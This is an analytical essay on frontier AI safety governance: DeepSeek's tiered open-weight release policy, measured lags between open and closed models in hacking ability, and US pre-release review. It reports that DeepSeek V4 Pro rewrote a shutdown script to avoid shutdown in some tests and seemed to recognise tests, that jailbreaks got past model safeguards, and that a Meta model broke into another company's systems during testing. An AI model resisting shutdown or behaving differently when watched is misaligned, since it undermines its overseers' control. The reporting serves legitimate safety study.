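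L3 covers models that match or beat the closed frontier in a risk area. DeepSeek may not publish an L3 model's weights unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company has recorded that margin internally. The ethics committee must also approve. If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek won't go ahead with the release and may suspend it, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to Ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

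Each model's published documentation must confirm that DeepSeek carried out the assessment, name the areas it covered, summarise the results and explain the decision to release the model. It must also describe the training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires its data, so a thorough description would be an improvement.

### What the policy leaves to DeepSeek

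The tiers depend on how a model compares with others on the market, so a model's tier can change when another company releases one. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on some measure of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2 and needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. If Moonshot publishes a model that scores 72 the week before, the same DeepSeek model drops into L1. It is just as dangerous, but publishing it now adds less to what attackers can already get.

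Meta's "uniquely enable" threshold has the same weakness, while OpenAI's fixed comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids it. DeepSeek partly guards against it by requiring staff who estimate a risk to record how much the release adds both at the margin and cumulatively, along with the severity, likelihood and sources of uncertainty. DeepSeek therefore recognises the objection that many small additions can amount to a large one, but only DeepSeek will see how much weight the cumulative figure gets.

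The threshold for the top tier, L3, also moves. It is set relative to models that people can reach through a service, since DeepSeek can hardly compare its models with those that OpenAI or Anthropic keep for internal use. If the incumbents slowed their releases, the closed frontier would stop rising and DeepSeek's next model would reach L3 sooner. On paper, then, restraint by the leaders would tighten the rule on an entrant, which is the opposite of what usually happens when a company holds back and its rivals don't. This effect depends on DeepSeek keeping the rule when breaking it would be most profitable.

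DeepSeek also reserves the most important decisions for itself. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish the full margin analysis for top-tier models. Outsiders may learn that a margin existed without learning how large it was or how DeepSeek calculated it. In the middle tier, the company must only "consider" a staged release. Stelling and colleagues found similar wording in most of the twelve Western and Asian frameworks.

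The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. They come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and outside experts join when the committee thinks it necessary. The policy also requires the people who evaluate a model to be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. That is better than letting the product team judge its own work, but both groups still work for the same company. Liu doubts that any company can be trusted to enforce such promises strictly when safety conflicts with commercial interest.

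### Concordia AI's test

DeepSeek had let outsiders examine one of its models shortly before it published the policy. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the August version of the company's flagship open-weight model. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and paid a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed and interpreted the tests. DeepSeek did not review the findings and had no power to change or block them.

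Concordia AI compared the model with its April predecessor, two open-weight rivals (Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3) and one closed rival (OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol). It covered five risk areas, one more than DeepSeek's policy, because it separated chemical from biological risks. It ran the tests with and without additional safeguards and checked its logs for signs that the model had refused to show its abilities, looked up answers or noticed it was being tested.

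In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of both the best closed and the best open-weight models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It did better than the human baseline on some biological tests, and Concordia AI thinks it might make certain laboratory problems easier for someone without much knowledge. It had only a limited ability to copy or improve itself.

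The results on safeguards were less comforting. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Extra guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, depending on the risk area. The model rewrote a shutdown script to avoid being turned off in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 per cent with them.

The shutdown figure is uncertain, and Concordia AI itself advises caution. The model often seemed to recognise well-known tests of this kind, so it may behave differently elsewhere. The jailbreak figures are more reliable and more relevant to open weights. They may overstate the model's safety, because Concordia AI tested it through an interface, as an ordinary customer would, while an attacker who has the weights can also retrain it.

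The policy places a model in L1 throughout if it is weaker than the best open-weight model in every area, so on these results V4 Pro would face the lightest conditions. It would still have to pass the ordinary assessment and the tests without service-level safeguards, but it would not need a red-line analysis or committee vote. The tiers sort models mainly by ability, but Concordia AI stresses that a model with lower dangerous capabilities doesn't necessarily carry a lower risk in use. A fairly capable model that is easy to jailbreak may do more harm than a stronger one that isn't.

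The strict parts of the policy also don't seem to bind DeepSeek yet. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek has promised to be careful with a kind of model it has probably not built, so the promise is easy to keep for now. But this may be the best time to make such a promise, because companies find it easier to accept a limit before they know which of their products it will stop.

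### Chinese rules and state support

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese trade body. They promised to create safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. These promises resembled the ones American companies had made to the White House, although they included no capability thresholds at which a company would hold a model back.

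The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025, comes closer to official policy, though it is guidance and carries no penalties. It lists loss of control as a risk of AI and warns that flaws in an open model can spread to products that others build on it. The framework gives officials and companies a common vocabulary, but each developer still has to decide when a model is too dangerous to publish.

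More of the technical content comes from researchers. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*. DeepSeek's policy refers to the framework's categories of red lines, which are outcomes that a developer must not let its models make possible. Concordia AI has also been paid to test a DeepSeek model. The terms of the test protected its independence reasonably well, but China would be better off with more than a few organisations able to both write standards and test models.

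Some of DeepSeek's rules that look voluntary may be compliance with Chinese law. China's rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, require organisations whose AI research touches on sensitive areas to set up an ethics committee with at least seven members, the same minimum that DeepSeek sets for its own. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have also had to follow content rules since August 2023, and many must undergo a security assessment. Those rules apply to services offered to people in the country, so they fit a hosted chatbot much better than model weights that anyone in the world can download. DeepSeek's rules for open weights go beyond what Chinese law clearly requires.

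The Chinese state meanwhile encourages companies to publish their models. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a stronger open-source AI community in its plan for spreading AI through the economy, and suggested that universities give students credit for open-source contributions. *开源大模型DeepSeek实现三个“首次”* (2025), a policy brief posted on a commerce ministry website earlier that year, praised DeepSeek for opening a new path for the industry and urged the country to make the most of the trend towards open models. Such briefs don't set policy, but this one's advice agreed with the State Council's later plan.

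An American developer can keep its weights closed without offending its government, but a Chinese developer that stopped publishing its weights would be abandoning a practice its government has encouraged. DeepSeek's policy reflects this. It begins by reaffirming the company's commitment to open weights, on much the same grounds as the industry's July letter, then presents the conditions for release as a way to keep the benefits of openness while managing the risk.

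### Shared norms or similar paperwork

On one reading, the incumbents' norms are spreading to companies outside their group. DeepSeek now has most of the elements of an incumbent's framework: named risks, tests before release, a body that can refuse approval, and conditions under which the company won't publish. Other Chinese developers are moving in the same direction. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, and Tencent had the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI test its Hy4 model before release, as Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*.

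DeepSeek and Anthropic have different customers, governments and release methods, but their documents describe several of the same dangers. This seems to fit Ostrom's view that a shared understanding of the problem can matter more than similarity between the members of a group. Neither the companies nor their governments would gain if someone used one of their models to start an epidemic, which may be why chemical and biological risks appear in both countries' frameworks.

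It is less clear that the incumbents deserve the credit. DeepSeek's four risk areas closely match those in the European Union's code of practice, and "systemic risk" is the term used in European law. Many American frameworks leave out one of the four, manipulation. The likeness may reflect a wish to sell in Europe, or the influence of Concordia AI, which the European AI Office chose this year as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on standards for outside evaluators. Bad publicity may also have played a part. Reuters published *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) in October, and Stan describes an earlier stress test in which the American research group FAR.AI found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle. If European buyers and outside testers were mainly responsible, the norms could keep spreading even if the incumbents relaxed their own rules.

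On a sceptical reading, developers with similar safety documents still have different incentives. The American chemical companies adopted the same codes and appointed similar staff, but this did not make their pollution fall any faster. DeepSeek needs open weights to reach foreign customers and has official encouragement to publish them, so its managers will have strong reasons to conclude that their safety margin is adequate. An incumbent faces a weaker form of this temptation because it can still withdraw a model that it released too early.

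The evidence so far is too thin to choose between these readings, because DeepSeek's policy is a few days old and the parts that would require a sacrifice have probably never applied. The outside test is some evidence of sincerity, since DeepSeek gave up control over findings that turned out to be partly embarrassing. But the test came after the August model was in use, and commissioning one report doesn't oblige DeepSeek to commission another. Z.ai's two-week delay was a real but small sacrifice.

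Developers seem alike enough to share rules on testing, outside evaluation and disclosure. DeepSeek has accepted versions of all three, and they would burden an open-weight company little more than a closed one. A common rule on when to withhold weights is much less likely, because the burden would fall almost entirely on open-weight developers. It would become more plausible if DeepSeek built a model that reached L3, withheld the weights and explained why, particularly if a competitor was about to publish a similar model.

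## How settled the industry is and how long the leaders stay ahead

A rule that suits every frontier AI developer today may cover the wrong companies or models within a year. The industry's membership, technology and accepted practices are still unsettled, although the few companies at the very top have kept their places. The most important factor for safety is the lag between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one. During that lag, the incumbents' precautions can keep a dangerous capability from most people who would misuse it, but afterwards anyone can download a model that has it.

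### Who is at the frontier

In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem step by step before answering. The Interconnects newsletter article *Kimi K3* attributes R1's success to DeepSeek turning to reasoning models sooner than many American companies. R1 had less effect on business than on the news. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the best open-weight models of summer 2026 can do many of the programming tasks that earn Anthropic its money.

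The lead among open-weight developers has since changed hands every few months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. It also noticed that more Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. On that index, DeepSeek's V3.2 of December 2025 scored 146, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 of January 2026 scored 148, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 of early April scored 150, and Kimi K2.6 scored 152 two weeks later. The margins of error overlap, but three companies released these four models in under five months.

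DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April, was the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Z.ai probably took the open-weight lead in June with GLM-5.2. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). The previous largest open model, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion (Willison, 2026). Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August. Some of the newcomers are American, such as Thinking Machines Lab. Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* mentions the lab's open-weight model, Inkling, alongside Alibaba's newly announced Qwen 3.8.

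The closed frontier has been steadier. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's index with 169 points (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the closest Google had come to the lead since February. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. These three companies often overtake one another, but they are the same three that made the early safety commitments, and no new entrant has passed all three. Kimi K3 came close in July, scoring 57 on another general index, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

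The entrants, too, change rank more often than they are replaced. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have produced most of the leading open-weight models since R1, so anyone recruiting open-weight developers to a safety programme would know which companies to approach.

### New methods and unsettled precautions

The technology is less settled than the list of companies. R1 depended on a new way of training models to reason, while Kimi K3, according to Interconnects, came from scaling up known methods. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and scaled up post-training, the later stage that shapes what a model does with what it has already learned. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3," the company wrote in its announcement, quoted by noze. About two months after GLM-5.2, Z.ai had a model so much better at hacking that the company delayed publishing the weights. A safety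 rule that required new tests only when a developer trained a new base model would not have covered GLM-5.3.

Developers also disagree about how to protect a model that is good at hacking. OpenAI's and Anthropic's registration requirements are permanent, whereas Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only about two weeks. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai also said it would reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users in a "trusted access" programme. That limit seems unlikely to hold once anyone can modify the weights.

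*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's remaining safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but government testers have found similar weaknesses in other open-weight models. CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 would help to develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

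Government policy has not set a common standard either. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly left out open ones, at least at first.

### One model, four lags

To measure the lag of an open-weight model, researchers usually look for the first closed model that did equally well on the same tests. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the calculation as

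gap = D − T,

where D is the open-weight model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model reached the same score. The subtraction is easy, but the result depends on the tests. GLM-5.2 shows how much. Besides yaroslavvb and CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it for a study of hacking ability, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

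| Ability tested in GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, on Artificial Analysis's index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Hacking ability (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| Long simulated network attacks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

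A safety rule should be based on how far other developers lag the leaders in the capability it is meant to control. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best closed models in one set of front-end coding tests. That result is weak evidence about whether the model could attack a company's network or help someone make a pathogen.

Developers can also train a model to do well on published tests, and open-weight developers may do so more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public and eight private benchmarks. Open models trailed by roughly four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Estimates that rely on public tests will therefore tend to understate how far the followers trail.

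Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the statistical test used. For each day from January to late May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last time the closed frontier was not better by a statistically significant margin. The average lag was four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the closed one, the average rose to six months for the same models and scores. Its previous study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, had found a lag of about three months.

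All of these figures use release dates, which can be some time after developers finish training their models. Suppose a closed developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight developer finishes an equal one in August and publishes it at once. The lag is four months if measured between releases and seven if measured from the end of training. Outsiders rarely know when training ended. Even a release date can be ambiguous. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, and Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 before publishing its weights.

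A lag also measures only the age of the closed model that a follower has matched, and the leaders may have moved a long way since. GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind on yaroslavvb's measure, yet it scored 51 when Claude Fable 5 scored 60. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi makes the same point about Kimi K3, estimating that it is at least four months behind and probably six. That is a shorter lag than before, but thezvi writes that "the months are denser now".

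### The lag in hacking ability

UK AISI's July 2026 study bears most directly on safety rules because it measures a specific danger. The institute gave models 70 short tasks that test skills such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography. The easiest tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, and the eight hardest usually need someone with over ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

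The institute also tested whether models could carry out a long attack on their own. In a simulation called "The Last Ones", a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability. UK AISI combined the results from the short tasks and the simulations and estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

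The institute trusts the long simulations less, because it has only a few of them and they contain no defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The estimate also describes the past. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had just shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen, and no open-weight model had yet had time to match them.

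In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but behind the best American models at 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so in about 20 cases.

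GLM-5.3 closed much of the gap a month later. On the same browser test, ExploitBench, the government testers had scored GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent and Kimi K3 at 32. Z.ai reported 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 78 for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Z.ai may have set up the test differently, but other evaluators also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still trailed the leading closed models.

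In October Epoch AI scored GLM-5.3 at 160 on the hacking version of its index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in early March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mythos Preview scored 165, and by October Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* seems to count the lag back from October. The gap between the release of GPT-5.4 and the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August is slightly under six months. Both figures are correct for different purposes, because the lag measured from the current date keeps growing until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

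The lag in hacking ability is probably still between four and seven months, as UK AISI estimated. It is less certain whether the lag is shrinking. The lag UK AISI measured narrowed between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch AI's estimates of the general lag rose slightly over much the same period, and differences in method could explain either trend. There is much less public evidence about biological weapons, for which a short lag would matter most, and UK AISI warns against applying its results to dangers other than hacking.

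### What closes the gap and what widens it

Followers need less computing power than the leaders did to reach the same level, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly an eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored almost as well. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if it were several times too high, Moonshot would have used much less computing power than OpenAI.

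Some of these improvements are public. Moonshot published a change to how a model's layers use one another's outputs, which let a model reach the same performance with 20 per cent less computing power. Anyone can use such a method, including the American leaders, so published research makes it easier to catch up but doesn't necessarily put the follower ahead.

Followers can also learn from the leaders' models by distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made the strongest claim, finding in a joint report in November that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Axios reported that researchers at the software company Graphistry suspected but did not prove that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. thezvi calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled".

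The leaders have an advantage in computing power. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A developer with more chips can train larger models, try more ideas and give a model more practice. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind under chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, though whether the crackdown will work is disputed.

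The leaders also keep some of their best models private for safety, cost or competitive reasons. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot use, and Epoch AI cannot score it, so published lags understate how far ahead the leading laboratories are. A secret lead of a year would give a developer more time to prepare, but outside defenders could not use that time unless the developer told them what was coming.

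### How much time a delay buys

Suppose that a leader would ordinarily release a dangerous model in month 0 but holds it back until month 3 for extra safety work. Left to themselves, open-weight developers would publish an equivalent between months 4 and 7. The count starts at the ordinary release date because UK AISI measured its lag from release to release.

If the followers work independently, the delay does not affect them, and an equivalent open-weight model without safeguards still appears between months 4 and 7. Defenders who first get access to the leader's model in month 3 then have only one to four months to use it to repair their software. A five-month delay would be worse for them, because the open-weight model might come out before they get access to the leader's.

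If the followers depend on the leader's outputs, they cannot start copying until the release. With a release in month 3, their equivalent appears four to seven months later, between months 7 and 10. Each month of delay postpones the danger by a month, and defenders still have the full four to seven months after release.

Most real followers probably do some of both. Let r be the month of release, L the lag from month 0, and θ the share of the leader's delay that passes to the followers, from 0 for independent followers to 1 for fully dependent ones. The unguarded equivalent arrives in month

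L + θr,

and defenders have L − (1 − θ)r months between the leader's release and that date.

| Followers | Release in month 3: equivalent appears | Time for defenders | Release in month 5: equivalent appears | Time for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (θ = 0) | Months 4 to 7 | 1 to 4 months | Months 4 to 7 | None to 2 months |
| Half dependent (θ = 0.5) | Months 5.5 to 8.5 | 2.5 to 5.5 months | Months 6.5 to 9.5 | 1.5 to 4.5 months |
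| Dependent (θ = 1) | Months 7 to 10 | 4 to 7 months | Months 9 to 12 | 4 to 7 months |

Nobody knows θ, but the hacking results give some idea of it. If followers mainly copied, they should be furthest behind where closed models refuse to help, since a refusal leaves little to copy. Kimi K3 fits this pattern because it scored near the top on general tests but completed no attack in the browser test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit, because CAISI found it closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

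The best real example is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than five months later. Fasano and colleagues consider the two models similarly strong at building complete attacks without human help, although Epoch AI scores GLM-5.3 slightly lower. Z.ai could not buy access to Mythos Preview, and says GLM-5.3 acquired the skill in post-training, which included practice in controlled environments. But GLM-5.3 may also have learned from GPT-5.5, which had been on public sale since April and was nearly as good as Mythos Preview.

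For hacking, this evidence suggests that the truth is closer to the independent case. Followers may depend more on leaders for general ability, because closed models answer almost any question and followers can freely collect the answers. A developer that is unsure should plan for independent followers, because wrongly assuming they are dependent would do more harm than the opposite mistake. Defenders who expect seven months and get one will leave many systems unprotected.

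Holding a model back from everyone is therefore a poor use of a lead. If the leader gives the model to trusted defenders in month 0 and to the public in month 3, the defenders have at least four to seven months before even independent followers catch up. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos Preview, and the organisations it selected found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

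The defenders' time also has to cover repairs, because finding a flaw early does little good if the fix takes months to install. Programmers often publish a fix to their source code before the fixed program reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each.

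### Rules that wear out

Frontier AI is too unsettled for rules to last unchanged, but developers can still agree on some. The leading companies are few and have kept their places through almost two years of rapid change, and the most likely entrants are known. However, an agreement may be out of date before its benefits have outweighed the effort of making it. In Ostrom's formula, each revision takes effort because members must devise new rules and change their practice, and frequent revision leaves less time to enjoy the benefits.

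Slow negotiation makes this worse. The Frontier Model Forum took a year to work out the scope of its information-sharing agreement. With open-weight models four to seven months behind, a capability that only closed models had when such talks began could be free to download before the talks finished.

Some rules would stay useful longer than others. A duty to test each new model for dangerous abilities and report serious accidents remains useful whoever leads and whatever training method comes next. A promise to withhold a particular hacking ability prevents most of the harm it can before an open-weight model offers the same ability. After that, the promise prevents less harm, but members still lose customers because of it. The members would then have to choose between relaxing the promise and persuading the entrants to adopt it.

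The member developers could make the testing duties permanent and review the restrictions at set intervals. A fixed expiry date would be risky, since they could drop a restriction on schedule even if no open-weight model yet offered the help it blocked. It would be safer to relax a restriction only after an outside body such as UK AISI or CAISI had tested the open-weight models and found that they already offered the same dangerous help.

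## Whether the benefits of membership can be withheld from outsiders

Once open-weight models offer a capability that members of a voluntary programme are withholding, continuing to withhold it loses the members customers and prevents little harm. Members then need another reason to stay, and a benefit doesn't give them one if outsiders can get it without running any tests.

Good conduct could bring AI developers several kinds of reward. The reward sizes in the table are rough judgements, since nobody has measured most of them.

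| Reward | Who gets it | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| Public trust in AI | Every developer | Large |
| Published safety research | Anyone who reads it | Moderate |
| Avoided disasters | Every developer, and everyone else | Potentially enormous |
| Government contracts | Companies that officials choose | Large, but loosely tied to safety |
| Early government testing | Developers of some closed models | Small |
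| Threat information | Members of the Frontier Model Forum and their contacts | Small |
| Better insurance terms | Nobody yet | None so far |
| Cloud services | Almost anyone who pays | Large, but not tied to safety |
| Advanced chips | Companies in permitted countries | Large, but not tied to safety |
| Customers who demand assurance | Developers those customers trust | Moderate, and shrinking as free models improve |

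A reward supports a safety programme only if a developer can earn it by keeping the rules and lose it by breaking them. Few large rewards work that way. Chips are the most valuable thing now withheld from outsiders, but a developer's access to them depends on its country rather than on whether it follows safety rules.

### Rewards for good conduct

Members can't keep public trust or safety from disasters to themselves. Responsible Care, for example, protected non-members' share prices as much as its members'. A developer could keep its safety research secret, but Anthropic publishes its techniques partly so that competitors will copy them.

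Governments could reward careful developers by buying from them, but the American government hasn't done so consistently. Stelling and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies and gave Anthropic the highest score. Since February 2026 the Department of Defense has been fighting in court to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank links the dispute to Anthropic's attempt to negotiate terms for military use of its models, and says OpenAI signed its own defence contract the day after. This gives other companies little reason to expect that a strong safety framework will win them government business.

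Threat information, such as the jailbreaks the Forum's members exchange, is easier to reserve for members. It is probably most useful to companies that run closed services and can block a new jailbreak the same day. It is much less useful to an open-weight developer, whose users can remove the model's refusals anyway. Insurance could become a stronger reward for membership, as it did for nuclear plants, but the mutual insurer for AI developers is still a proposal.

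Cloud companies could refuse to host models from developers that ignore safety. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all belong to the Forum, rent out many of the computers on which businesses run open-weight models. They would lose income by refusing, and a joint refusal might break competition law.

### The American review of new models

The US government's review of frontier models before release is the clearest attempt to build an arrangement with members and outsiders. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the government's testing centre, evaluate their models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated similar agreements from 2024.

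In his executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump asked officials to design a broader voluntary scheme within 60 days. The National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model was covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

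The 30 days were a compromise. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A full 30-day review could use up between a seventh and a quarter of a leader's four-to-seven-month head start in hacking ability.

The scheme soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

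The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and that the scheme amounts to licensing. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also calls it a "de facto licensing regime". The threat may not explain OpenAI's cooperation, because a source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

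On 4 August officials showed the finished framework to invited companies. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. The White House said it would not publish the text.

Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but that the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Under the framework, developers should submit models that are nearly ready for release. During the review they would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit their own employees' access. Limiting employees' access could slow research at a company that uses its newest models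 in that work.

### What participants gain

A participant gets some say over which organisations receive its model early, and an earlier warning of any objection. The main benefit is probably a lower risk of an order like the one Anthropic received, but this helps only companies that the government can threaten. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source familiar with the discussions said that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that."

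Participants might also win customers who want a model that the government has examined. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller and open-weight developers fear buyers will turn to "government-approved" closed models, and that some don't know whether they could submit a model of their own. But secrecy makes the approval less valuable, because buyers can't judge it without knowing what the reviewers tested or what would have counted as failure.

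Secrecy may also keep companies out. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They argued that keeping it secret could entrench the biggest laboratories and leave open-source companies uninformed. Another group, Protect Democracy, sued for the framework's release. The six companies that signed the White House's later accord were again large American ones: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

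### Whether the exclusion rewards staying out

The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for American companies' open-weight models, while Axios reported the exclusion without that limit. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported almost immediately that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

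Excluding open-weight models from the US government's risk review gives developers an odd incentive to publish their weights. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, broke into another company's systems during a safety test after a contractor mistakenly left an internet connection open. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) points out that this plan would spare the new model a review that a closed model like its predecessor would need. Review before release matters more for an open-weight model because nobody can recall it afterwards.

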